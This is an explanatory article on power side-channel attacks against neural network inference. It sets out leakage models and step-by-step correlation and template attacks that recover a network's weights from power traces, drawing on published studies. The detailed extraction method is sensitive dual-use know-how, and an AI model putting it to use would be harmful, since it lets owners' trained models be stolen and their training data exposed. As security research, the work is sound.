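# Power side channels in neural network inference, and masking with randomised shares

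## Why power consumption depends on the data a network processes

A power side channel is an unintended leak of information through the current a chip draws. Digital circuits consume slightly different amounts of power when they process different numbers, so anyone who measures that power closely enough learns something about the numbers, including ones the chip never outputs. In a neural network, the most valuable of these are the weights, which are learned in training and determine how the network turns an input such as an image into an output such as a label. Masking, the most widely used defence, splits each sensitive number into random shares and computes on the shares instead.

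Power analysis began as a way to recover cryptographic keys. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun described how to recover a smart card's secret key from measurements of its current, and reported extracting keys from almost 50 different products. Their method exploited leakage from the chip and needed no mathematical flaw in the cipher. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to neural networks running on two small microcontrollers, and recovered the layer sizes, activation functions and weights. At the time, they knew of no publicly available network implementation protected against side channels.

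### From switching transistors to a trace

Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, in which a low voltage on a wire represents 0 and a high voltage represents 1. Each wire, together with the transistors attached to it, behaves like a small capacitor. The chip charges this capacitor from the power supply to change the bit from 0 to 1, and drains it to ground to change the bit back. *Investigations of Power Analysis Attacks on Smartcards* (Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan, 1999) describes a second current, which runs straight from supply to ground because both transistors of a logic gate conduct for an instant while the voltage is changing. Neither current flows when a bit keeps its value.

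Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for this switching power:

P = α · C · V² · F

Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, F the clock frequency and α the activity factor, the fraction of the time that transistors are switching. The designer and the operating settings fix C, V and F, but the activity factor depends on what the chip is doing and partly on the data. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives the example that adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may switch more transistors than adding 01 and 00. Chips also draw a static current when nothing switches, and as transistors have shrunk, the power this uses has become comparable to the switching power in many devices. The usual attacks on networks still target the switching power.

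Measuring a chip's power consumption takes little equipment. The attacker inserts a small resistor, called a shunt, into the chip's power or ground line. The chip's current flows through the shunt, so dividing the voltage across it by its resistance gives the current. An oscilloscope samples that voltage throughout one inference, which is one run of the trained network on one input. The resulting list of numbers, called a trace, records the device's power consumption over time. Sampling a one-millisecond operation five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points. The attacker can instead record the chip's electromagnetic emission with a probe held near it, and analyse the recording in much the same way.

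Two studies of neural networks illustrate the resolution of these measurements. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020) measured a chip clocked at 24 MHz through a 10-milliohm shunt and an amplifier, taking 250 million samples per second, or about ten per clock cycle. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) took only four samples per cycle from a 7.37 MHz microcontroller running a network of 67 weights. Each trace held 24,400 samples and covered less than a millisecond, and the single multiplication they wanted to observe lay within the first 1,000 samples.

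The effect of the data on any one sample is small. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues demonstrated this on a smart card with 4,000 traces of encryptions under a known key. Knowing the key, they could work out one particular bit that the card computed at one particular moment, and they sorted the traces by the value of that bit. On the instrument's scale of 0 to 255, the power at that moment averaged 121.9 when the bit was 0 and 116.9 when it was 1, with a standard deviation of about 10 in both groups. The two distributions overlap so heavily that one trace reveals next to nothing about the bit. But averaging shrinks the noise, and with roughly 2,000 traces on each side a gap of 5 units is some fifteen times its standard error. (That a 0 cost more than a 1 here is an accident of the circuit's layout. In another chip it could be the reverse.)

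### Hamming weight and Hamming distance

To exploit such differences an attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts relative power consumption from the values being processed. The two common ones just count bits. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1s in it, so the 8-bit value 10110010 has a Hamming weight of 4. The Hamming distance between two successive values is the number of bits that change from one to the next. If 11011001 replaces 10110010, five bits change:

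| | Bits | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | 10110010 | 4 |
| New value | 11011001 | 5 |
| Exclusive-or (1 where the two differ) | 01101011 | 5 |

Hamming distance follows from the physics above, since only the bits that change draw switching current. Messerges and colleagues found that, on one 8-bit smart card, the measured voltage pulse varied by about 6.5 millivolts for each additional bit that changed on the data bus, the wires that carry values between memory and processor. Hamming weight is the right count when the earlier state is always the same. For example, some chips charge every line of the bus before each transfer, so the current depends only on how many lines the new value pulls down to 0.

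A single formula covers both cases. In 2004 Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, wrote the power consumed as

power = a · H(D ⊕ R) + c

where D is the new value, R the value it replaces, ⊕ the bitwise exclusive-or, H the Hamming weight and a a scale factor. Everything unrelated to the data, noise included, goes into c. With R = 0 the formula reduces to the Hamming weight of D. It assumes that every bit costs the same, and that a rise from 0 to 1 costs as much as a fall. Neither is exactly true, and a refinement called switching distance gives rises and falls different prices. An attacker can often do without it, because the model only has to predict which values draw more power than others, not how many milliwatts. As a rule of thumb, Batina and colleagues name Hamming weight for microcontrollers and Hamming distance for custom chips, graphics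 processors and FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user can configure).

### What the chip computes during inference

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the neuron's inputs, the w's its weights, b a constant called the bias and f a nonlinear activation function. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first layer's inputs are pixels or sensor readings, and each later layer takes the outputs, or activations, of the layer before. In a fully connected layer each neuron has a weight for every input, whereas a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at each position in the image. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the device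 picks the class with the largest score.

Nearly all the arithmetic sits in the weighted sums, and the hardware builds these up by multiply-accumulate steps. Starting from z₀ = 0, each step multiplies an input by its weight and adds the product to the running sum:

zᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ + zᵢ₋₁

*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical circuit, which has a multiplier, an adder, and a register that holds the running sum, and completes one step per clock cycle. Each new sum overwrites the old one in the register, so the power varies with the Hamming distance between the two. The first product overwrites a zero, so the power at that step varies with the product's Hamming weight.

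The number of bits that change in the register depends on the secret weight. Suppose the first input is 7 and the weight is 6. The register goes from 0 to 42, or 00101010 in binary, and three bits change. If the weight were 9, the register would go to 63, or 00111111, and six bits would change. With the original weight of 6, if the second input is 9 and its weight is 5, the sum then rises from 42 to 87, or 01010111, and six bits change. These running sums are intermediate values, meaning numbers the hardware holds or computes between the input and the final output. They are useful to an attacker because each one combines an input the attacker knows with a weight the attacker doesn't.

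A single power measurement rarely identifies the weight. With an input of 7, a weight of 5 would have put 35 (00100011) into the register and changed three bits, the same number as a weight of 6. An input of 3 distinguishes the two weights, because their products, 15 and 18, have four 1s and two 1s respectively. Correlation power analysis, the standard attack, applies this comparison to many inputs and many candidate weights at once.

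The bits that represent a weight depend on the number format. A binarised neural network (BNN) allows only −1 and +1 as weights and activations. The hardware stores them as 0 and 1, and multiplies two values by checking whether their bits match. This saves memory and circuitry but reduces accuracy somewhat, so BNNs suit small devices. Fixed-point numbers are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. With four fractional bits, 00010111 (the integer 23) stands for 23/16, or 1.4375. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) uses fixed-point numbers because masking works well on integers and poorly on floating-point numbers. Floating-point numbers resemble scientific notation in base two. The common 32-bit version has one sign bit, eight bits for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. It covers a wide range of magnitudes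 but has to round, so 1.43 is stored as about 1.42999995.

### The attacker and the prize

Most of the literature assumes roughly the same attacker, whom Dubey and colleagues describe in terms borrowed from cryptography. The attacker either has the device or can monitor its power remotely, and knows the inputs and the design of both the network and the hardware. Only the trained parameters are secret. The attacker does not need the network's output, unlike in attacks that reconstruct a model by querying it and studying the answers. The attacker also does not tamper with the device. Athanasiou and colleagues rule out opening the chip's package and injecting faults into the computation. Their example is someone who buys a health monitor, feeds it inputs and records its power consumption.

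The assumption most open to question is that the attacker knows the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Brosch and colleagues start with an attacker who doesn't know it, but then set the problem aside because earlier work had already recovered architectures from side-channel traces. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) assumes this knowledge outright and adds that many products use published architectures. Both arguments are reasonable for standard image classifiers but weaker for an unusual in-house design.

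For stealing weights, an attacker with physical access to the device is the main concern. Companies increasingly run trained networks on cameras, drones and vehicles rather than in data centres, to cut delays and keep users' data local, and this puts the weights in hardware that strangers own. The evidence for remote attacks is weaker. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, measured a victim network's power fluctuations without an oscilloscope, using a sensor circuit placed on the same FPGA. But they reconstructed input images, not weights, and they note that commercial clouds still assign each FPGA to one customer at a time. Some processors also report their own power consumption to software, though Qaiss and colleagues suspect that these readings are too coarse to recover weights.

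The most obvious reason to steal a network's parameters is that they are expensive to produce. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, cite an estimate of over $100 million for training large language models such as GPT-4. Models of that size run in data centres, where attackers can't easily attach a shunt resistor to measure power. The networks in cameras and wearables cost much less, but they can still take years of data collection, labelling and tuning. Batina and colleagues argue that a thief who tried to train a rival network instead would often lack the training data, and would struggle to arrive at the same parameters without it.

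An attacker who has stolen the weights can also search offline for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them, and then use these against the real device. The weights also retain traces of the training data. Membership inference tests whether a given person's record was in the training set, and model inversion tries to reconstruct features of that data. Both work better when the attacker knows the weights, as Athanasiou and colleagues point out. This matters a good deal if the training set consisted of medical records.

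Hardware designers defend against timing attacks, which infer secrets from how long a computation takes, by building circuits that take the same number of cycles and perform the same sequence of operations whatever the data. This is not enough against power analysis. Brosch and colleagues split total power into four parts: one that depends on the operation, one that depends on the data, a constant, and noise. A fixed schedule makes the first part identical from one inference to the next, but the second still varies with the data. The network that Dubey and colleagues attacked ran in constant time with a constant flow of operations, yet its registers flipped different numbers of bits for different weights. In the example above, the multiplications by 6 and by 9 both finish in one clock cycle, but the first changes three bits of the register and the second changes six.

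## How one weight is recovered from traces

In correlation power analysis (CPA), the attacker guesses a weight's value, predicts how the chip's power consumption would vary between inputs if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with the traces. After trying every plausible value, the attacker keeps the one whose prediction fits best. Brier and colleagues developed the method to attack cryptographic chips, and later researchers applied it to neural networks.

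### Correlation power analysis step by step

1. Run the network on many known inputs, usually random ones, and record one trace for each.
2. Choose an intermediate value that depends on a known input and on only a few secret bits. The product of the first input and the first weight is the simplest choice.
3. List the candidates. An 8-bit weight has 256 of them.
4. For each candidate, work out the intermediate value for every input, and convert it to a predicted power with the Hamming weight or Hamming distance.
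5. At each sample position in the trace, correlate the predictions with the measurements.
6. Keep the candidate that reaches the highest correlation anywhere, and go on to the next weight.

The measure of fit in step 5 is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here hᵢ is the predicted power for trace i, pᵢ is the measured power at the chosen position, and h̄ and p̄ are the averages over all traces. The result lies between −1 and 1. Adding a constant to every measurement, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves it unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to know a or c in Brier and colleagues' formula. Attackers usually compare absolute values because some measurement set-ups invert the signal.

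The attacker doesn't need to know in advance when the multiplication happens. Athanasiou and colleagues attacked a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that classified motion-sensor readings into 14 activities. They took 10,000 power traces, computed the Hamming weight of the product of the input and one guessed weight, and correlated it with the power measured at each sample position. The correlation peaked around sample 11,000. Such a peak supports the guess and shows where the multiplication occurs in the trace.

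Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can calculate the running sum after the first step for each trace, then predict the next sum, zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + wᵢxᵢ, for every candidate value of the next weight. Because the attacker recovers the weights one at a time, the work grows only in proportion to their number. A neuron with 784 weights of 8 bits takes 784 rounds of 256 candidates, or about 200,000 trials, whereas guessing all the weights together would mean 256⁷⁸⁴ combinations. The same traces work for every round because they also record the later multiplications. After recovering the first layer, the attacker computes its activations and uses them as the known inputs of the second, although any wrong weight introduces errors into the predictions that depend on it.

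### A small example

Suppose the secret weight is 3, the attacker feeds in the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 6, and the power equals the Hamming weight of the product with no noise at all. The products are 3, 9, 15 and 18. In binary these are 00011, 01001, 01111 and 10010, so the four measurements are 2, 2, 4 and 2. The attacker compares them with the predictions for each candidate:

| Input | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 (true) | Weight 5 | Weight 6 | Weight 7 |
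|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Correlation** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.17 | 1 | undefined |

For candidate 1, the predictions average 1.75 and deviate from that by −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The measurements average 2.5 and deviate by −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The products of the paired deviations sum to 0.5. The squared deviations sum to 0.75 for the predictions and 3 for the measurements, and the square root of the product of these sums is 1.5. The correlation is therefore 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33.

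The formula gives no result for candidate 7 with these four inputs. The products, 7, 21, 35 and 42, each have three 1s in binary, so the predictions are all the same and the formula divides by zero. Adding a fifth input of 9 would fix this, since its product, 63, has six 1s.

On real hardware, most of the variation in power at any sample is unrelated to the targeted value. If that value accounts for 1% of the variance, the right candidate's correlation settles near 0.1, the square root of 0.01. More traces don't raise this correlation, but they shrink the correlations that wrong candidates show by chance. With n traces, a prediction unrelated to the power has a chance correlation of roughly 1/√n. This is 0.1 after 100 traces, as large as the right candidate's correlation, but falls to 0.01 after 10,000, where the right candidate stands out clearly.

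### Doubled and negated weights

Candidate 6 is a different problem, because it ties with the true weight and no further input would separate them. Doubling a binary number moves every bit one place to the left and adds a 0 at the end, so 6x always has as many 1s as 3x. The attacker can break the tie by attacking the running sum instead. Suppose the second weight is 5 and the second inputs in the four inferences are 4, 2, 1 and 3. The register first holds 3, 9, 15 and 18, and then changes to 23, 19, 20 and 33. Its Hamming distances at that moment are 2, 3, 4 and 4. Guesses at the two weights together now predict:

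| First input | Second input | Weights 3, 5 (true) | Weights 3, 10 | Weights 6, 5 | Weights 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | 1 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1 |

Doubling only one of the weights no longer doubles the sum, so the fit gets worse. The pair 6 and 10 remains a candidate because both weights are doubled. The limits of the number format usually rule it out. Signed 8-bit weights stop at 127, so a single weight of 64 or more in the same neuron rules out the doubled version, and a single odd weight rules out the halved one. Sign changes also help. When the running sum goes from positive to negative or back, doubling shifts one changing bit off the top of the register, so the two predictions differ by one.

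Brosch and colleagues found a more practical reason to skip the first product. They took 100,000 traces of a circuit with 8-bit weights and inputs and a 32-bit register, on an FPGA running at 1 MHz. The correct value of the first weight did not rank first, even with only one multiply-accumulate unit in the circuit. While the register stored the first product, the chip was also loading the next input, which dominated the power consumption. One step later the chip was still loading an input, but the Hamming distance between the two running sums no longer resembled that activity. Guessing the first two weights together gives 65,536 candidates, and the correct pair ranked first after about 20,000 traces. The attacker can then recover the remaining weights one at a time, with 256 candidates each.

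However, the right pair correlated only slightly better than the best wrong one, at about 0.79 compared with about 0.77. In a noise-free simulation, the figures were 1 and about 0.2.

Floating-point weights have similar look-alikes. Doubling such a number raises its exponent by one and leaves its fraction unchanged. Qaiss and colleagues compared the true first weight of a sum with its closest rival among the values that differ only in the exponent. In at least 98% of cases, the Hamming weights of the two products differed by at most one. That was enough to separate the two candidates in a noiseless simulation, but the researchers expect it to be of little use on real measurements. The sign is even harder to recover. If no input is negative, as with raw pixels and ReLU outputs, replacing a weight w by −w changes only the sign bit of each non-zero product. The predictions for those products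 all shift by one, and a constant shift does not affect the correlation. Inputs of zero disturb this pattern, but in the researchers' test the two sets of predictions still correlated at above 0.998.

From the second weight onwards, the attacker can use the previous sum to separate most of these candidates, because adding a product to a known non-zero sum gives a different fraction from adding twice the product or subtracting it. The exception is again a change to every weight at once. If all the weights in a neuron change sign, every running sum does too, so the ambiguity remains.

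### Two microcontrollers

The best-known demonstration on neural networks is *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of their 2018 study. They measured electromagnetic emission instead of supply current. They opened the package of an ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit microcontroller, held a small probe close to the chip, and recorded its emission as it multiplied known inputs between −1 and 1 by a secret weight. They argued that the attack would also work through an intact package with a better antenna, but did not test this.

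The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, and testing 2³² candidates for each would have been slow, so the team limited the search to values between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. Because the chip's registers hold only 8 bits, it stores a 32-bit product one byte at a time. Each byte leaks its own Hamming weight, so the team could correlate the traces with each byte separately. They recovered the fraction first, which required testing only about 500 values because negative candidates are redundant, and then recovered the sign and exponent in the same way. About 1,000 traces were enough.

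In one experiment, the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, because a wrong fraction correlated better than the right one. A network with a weight that is off by less than a thousandth still behaves almost exactly as before, which is the reason for much of the optimism about extracting networks. The same attack on a cipher would need to recover every bit correctly, because a key with one wrong bit is useless for decryption.

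Batina and colleagues then repeated the attack on an ARM Cortex-M3, a faster 32-bit microcontroller of a type common in wearables, where it needed about twice as many measurements. They recovered a handwritten-digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons. The recovered weights were off by 0.0025 on average, and accuracy fell from 98.16% to 98.15%. They also recovered a small convolutional network that sorts colour pictures into ten classes, and its accuracy fell from 78.47% to 78.11%.

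The convolutional network used 8-bit fixed-point numbers and took many more traces. When the attackers targeted the product in the wide integer variable where the program first stored it, the correlation for the correct weight was only about 0.1, and they needed around 50,000 traces to separate it from the wrong ones. When they targeted the product after its conversion to 8 bits, the correlation rose to about 0.34 and 10,000 traces were enough. The wide variable probably required so many traces because neighbouring candidates give almost the same predicted leakage as the true weight, so the attacker has to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one only slightly smaller. Chance alone can't explain the 50,000 traces, since chance correlations are below 0.01 with that many.

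For another network on the same chip, with an inference time of 9.8 milliseconds, recording and saving each trace took a little over a second, partly because the oscilloscope averaged ten repetitions to reduce noise. At that rate, collecting 50,000 traces would take about 14 hours, which is inconvenient but feasible for an attacker who owns the device.

### A parallel binarised network

A microcontroller multiplies one pair of numbers at a time, which exposes each product in the power trace. Dubey and colleagues chose a harder target, a binarised network on an FPGA that computes up to 1,024 additions in parallel. The network has three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

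The circuit keeps each pixel's value if its weight is +1 and negates it if the weight is −1, then feeds the results into an adder tree. Over ten stages, the tree adds the values in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on until one number remains. Registers between the stages hold the intermediate sums so that the tree can start on new values in every clock cycle. The attack targeted these registers because on an FPGA they draw much more power than the logic between them.

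For four neighbouring pixels a, b, c and d, a first-stage register holds −a−b, −a+b, a−b or a+b, depending on two weights. The second-stage register below it holds ±a±b±c±d, depending on four weights. The attacker knows the pixels, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of weights to test. A third-stage register would involve eight weights and 256 combinations, and a fourth-stage register 65,536 combinations. Attacking the second stage keeps the number of combinations small while still recovering four weights at a time.

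The researchers wrote a simulator to predict the power from Hamming distances. It tracks the contents of every register and adds up the bit changes in each cycle. With 100,000 traces, two of the 16 guesses produced a peak at the moment of the targeted addition, and the other 14 showed no correlation. The peak for the correct guess crossed the 99.99% confidence threshold after roughly 40,000 to 45,000 traces. With n traces, chance correlations exceed about 3.9/√n only once in 10,000 times, which implies that the true correlation was about 0.02. The four targeted weights therefore explained roughly 0.04% of the variation in the chip's power.

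The second peak belonged to the correct guess with all four signs reversed. Reversing the signs negates the sum, and the usual way to negate a binary number is to flip all its bits and add 1. The predicted bit changes for the negated guess therefore match or mirror the true ones almost exactly. Dubey and colleagues expected this second peak and did not regard it as an obstacle. The rest of the tree leaks in the same way, and an attacker can use one set of traces for all of it. The bias enters after the tenth stage. An attacker can guess it there and correlate as before, or use the sign of the activation function's output.

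Their success seems at first to conflict with the FPGA experiments of Brosch and colleagues, in which modest parallelism made the attack fail. With eight or more multiply-accumulate units running in parallel, 100,000 traces were not enough to rank any correct candidate first. Even in a noise-free simulation, the attack stopped working at around 15 units.

The inputs probably explain this. In the circuit that Brosch and colleagues built, every unit receives the same input at the same time and multiplies it by the weight of a different neuron. The power of the other units therefore varies with the input the attacker uses to make predictions, so wrong candidates also correlate partly with the measured power, and more traces don't remove this correlation. In the adder tree, most of the registers working alongside the targeted one hold sums of other pixels. When the inputs are random and independent,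 those registers only add noise, which averages out over many traces. Brosch and colleagues also say more generally that an attacker can compensate for parallelism by taking more measurements if the inputs are independent. For a shared input, they suggest holding a fine electromagnetic probe over a few of the units instead, which they consider a more advanced attack and did not try.

### Learning the leakage beforehand

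Correlation power analysis (CPA) needs no preparation. The attacker assumes that power consumption is linear in the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of the data, then picks the candidate secret whose predicted power correlates best with the measured traces. In a profiled attack, the attacker first programs a device they control with known secrets and records many traces to learn how much power the chip draws for each class of values and how the noise behaves. The attacker then records traces from the victim's device and finds the secret that makes them most probable.

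The classic version is the template attack, which Chari, Rao and Rohatgi described in *Template Attacks* as the strongest form of side-channel attack in an information-theoretic sense. They designed it for cases where the attacker can obtain only one or a few traces from the victim. The attacker needs an identical device that they can program at will. Getting one may not be difficult if the target is a mass-market product built around a standard microcontroller, since anyone can buy the same chip.

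In October 2026, Fillo and colleagues used the technique to recover all 32 bits of a network weight. Their target was the first weight of a small fully connected network on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller, which multiplied floating-point numbers in software. They recorded 50,000 traces for profiling. After every 100 traces they loaded new random weights between −2 and 2, making 500 different networks, and they varied the input each time. From these traces they learned how the targeted multiplication leaks, regardless of the network's other weights.

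The researchers sorted the profiling traces by the Hamming weight of the product, which for a 32-bit number gives 33 classes. They kept only the five moments in the trace where power correlated most strongly with the Hamming weight, with absolute correlations between 0.74 and 0.93. The template for class c consists of the average power μ_c at those five moments and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how large the noise is at each moment and how it varies together across moments. Only 16 of the 33 classes had at least 30 traces, so the researchers estimated the averages for the other 17 by fitting a straight line.

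Each trace from the attacked network then contributes a score to every candidate weight:

score = −½ (t − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ_c)

Here t holds the five measured values, and c is the class that the candidate predicts for that input. The score is the negative squared distance between the measurement and the template, scaled by the noise, so a perfect match scores zero. The attacker adds the scores over all the traces and picks the candidate with the highest total. One trace gives the attacker little information, because the noise at the strongest moments was two to three times the gap between neighbouring classes.

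Scoring every 32-bit number would take too long, so they searched in three stages:

| Stage | Candidates | Bits of the product in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 40,001 values from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.0001 | Top 17 |
| Fine | 201 values around each of the six best, in steps of 0.000001 | Top 23 |
| Exact | 22,550 values: the 512 representable numbers on either side of the best one, with both signs and several powers of two | All 32 |

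The early stages leave out the low bits because including them would penalise candidates that are close to the true weight but not equal to it. Such a candidate gets the high bits of the product mostly right, but its low bits are essentially random.

The true weight was 1.43. With 1,000 traces, the coarse stage left six candidates: 1.4299, 0.7150, 0.3575, 0.1787, 0.0894 and −1.4300. These are approximately the weight, a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it, and its negative. The fine stage selected the correct candidate and refined it to within 33 representable numbers of the true value, which the exact stage then recovered. To measure reliability, the researchers repeated the attack 100 times on random selections from a pool of 5,000 traces. The attack recovered every bit in 64% of runs with 38 traces, 88% with 73, 99% with 171 and 100% with 263 or more.

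When traces were added in the order of recording, the true weight outscored all 1,024 of its neighbours in the exact stage after only seven traces. Candidates that differed from it by a power-of-two factor took many more traces to rule out. On the same sequence, the attack kept returning the weight divided by 256 until trace 446. This was the network's first multiplication, so there was no previous sum to distinguish these candidates from the true weight.

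The targets are too different to credit profiling for the gap between 171 traces and the 20,000 or 45,000 of the CPA attacks. Fillo and colleagues attacked a slow processor that did one thing at a time, and its software multiplication spread the leakage of a single product over many clock cycles. They also found that average power fell almost linearly as the Hamming weight rose, as CPA assumes. A plain CPA might have done quite well on the same traces, but they did not report one.

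The set-up was favourable in other ways. All 100 repetitions concerned one weight with one value, so the 99% measures how reliably the attack finds 1.43, and other weights could be easier or harder. The firmware raised a signal just before each inference, which lined up the traces automatically. The researchers also profiled and attacked the same physical board, reprogramming it in between. Choudary and Kuhn (2014), in *Template Attacks on Different Devices*, warned that such evaluations can miss practical problems that appear when the attacker profiles one device and attacks another. Power consumption can differ slightly between two chips of the same model, and between measurement sessions on the same chip. A real thief would have to profile a purchased copy, and the resulting templates might not fit the victim's device. Fillo and colleagues leave testing across devices, along with deeper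 layers, to future work.

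## From one weight to a whole network, and what else leaks

To steal a whole network, an attacker has to recover hundreds of thousands or millions of weights. When Qaiss and colleagues investigated how well this works in November 2026, they knew of no attack that had extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from a device. The digit classifier that Batina and colleagues copied from a microcontroller had only four hidden layers, and attacks on larger networks had extracted at most the first two layers.

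### Extraction with perfect measurements

Qaiss and colleagues simulated their power traces rather than measuring a chip. They computed the running sums inside a network and recorded the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of each. A simulated trace is a list of these counts, with no noise, so the attacker had better measurements than any real instrument could deliver. They then ran correlation power analysis on the traces. If the attack recovered a weight incorrectly, it still used that weight in its predictions for later ones.

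Their main target was a trained network with six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 weights. It sorts small colour pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes with 84.45% accuracy. For comparison, they simulated the same kind of attack on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. Fewer than ten traces revealed the full AES key, while some of the network's weights were still wrong after 150,000 traces.

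Without noise, the true weight predicts the measurements perfectly if the attacker has the earlier weights right. A wrong candidate fits equally well only if it predicts the same bit counts in every trace. Such ties are rare in a cipher, because each step scrambles its input and a small change to the key produces an unrelated result. In a network, two almost equal weights produce almost equal products, and the arithmetic often makes the results identical.

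### How rounding hides a weight

The target network computes with 16-bit floating-point numbers. A floating-point number keeps a fixed count of binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers grow. Take a toy format that keeps three binary digits after the leading 1. Its numbers are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2, but 1 apart between 8 and 16, and 4 apart between 32 and 64. Suppose that the input is 1 and the attacker has to decide between two neighbouring weights, 1.125 and 1.25. The result depends on the running sum to which the chip adds the product:

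| Sum so far | Exact new sum, weight 1.125 | Stored | Exact new sum, weight 1.25 | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.625 | 1.625 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 9.125 | 9 | 9.25 | 9 |
| 32 | 33.125 | 32 | 33.25 | 32 |

In the first row, the register holds different values for the two weights, so a measurement could distinguish them. In the second row, both sums round to 9. In the third row, the product is too small to change the sum, so the register would hold 32 even for a weight of zero.

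The 16-bit format keeps ten digits after the leading 1, but the same thing happens. Qaiss and colleagues counted how often the true weight and its nearest neighbour led to the same stored value. Rounding the product alone caused this for about 25% of inputs on average. For the second weight in a sum, the addition raised the share to about 50%. For weights late in a long sum, it approached 100%, because the running sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products. Each neuron in the first fully connected layer adds up 2,048 products, and errors in this layer were among the slowest to disappear.

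More traces help because, in a noise-free simulation, a single input that separates the two candidates is enough to break a tie. For a late weight, the attacker may have to wait a long time for such an input. The leakage model also matters. Two different sums can have the same number of 1s, and the researchers found such coincidences less common with the Hamming distance than with the Hamming weight.

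### Why deep layers are harder

Correlation power analysis needs inputs that vary. The attacker can vary the inputs to the first layer, but the inputs to each later layer are the activations of the layer before, and a classifier gradually discards whatever distinguishes one picture of a cat from another. ReLU also produces many zeros. As a result, some activations in the deep layers take only a few distinct values across thousands of pictures. If an activation is zero in every trace, the weight that multiplies it never affects the sum, so the attacker can't recover it.

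The choice of inputs therefore matters more than earlier attacks on networks had assumed. With 10,000 traces, random pixels produced more errors than natural pictures in nearly every layer, and the difference grew with depth. Pictures that the network mostly misclassified also produced more errors than ordinary ones from the fifth convolutional layer onwards. An attacker trying to recover the deep layers would do better with the kind of data the device was designed to process.

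Earlier experiments had also often used untrained networks with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues tested two of these with the architecture of their main target. When they drew the weights uniformly between −5 and 5, the activations grew until they overflowed the 16-bit format in the fourth convolutional layer. When they used the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common programming library, the activations shrank towards zero. In both networks, the activations lost the variety that the attack needs, and every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards, whereas the attack got much further into the trained network.

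### Copies that are good enough

A thief rarely needs every bit. Qaiss and colleagues also measured how many noise-free traces it took to produce a copy that classified pictures as accurately as the original. They added two larger and more common image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18:

| Network | Layers with weights | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
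| Small network | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

These figures are for the Hamming distance. With the Hamming weight, even the small network took 20,000 traces. For ResNet-18, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the extraction failed in the second-to-last layer. Processing those traces took about 2,400 hours on a graphics card, and renting one for that long would cost over $5,000.

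The researchers conclude that the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of layers. Three networks are limited evidence for such a rule, especially as the third gives only a lower limit. But the layers within VGG-11 followed a similar pattern: the second took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The number of weights seems to matter much less, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number.

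VGG-11 also required two improvements to the attack. The first relies on the fact that a convolutional layer applies the same weight at many positions in the image. When the attacker always observed the same position, 40,000 traces did not produce a working copy. The attack succeeded when the attacker chose, for each weight, the position where the weight's input took the most distinct values.

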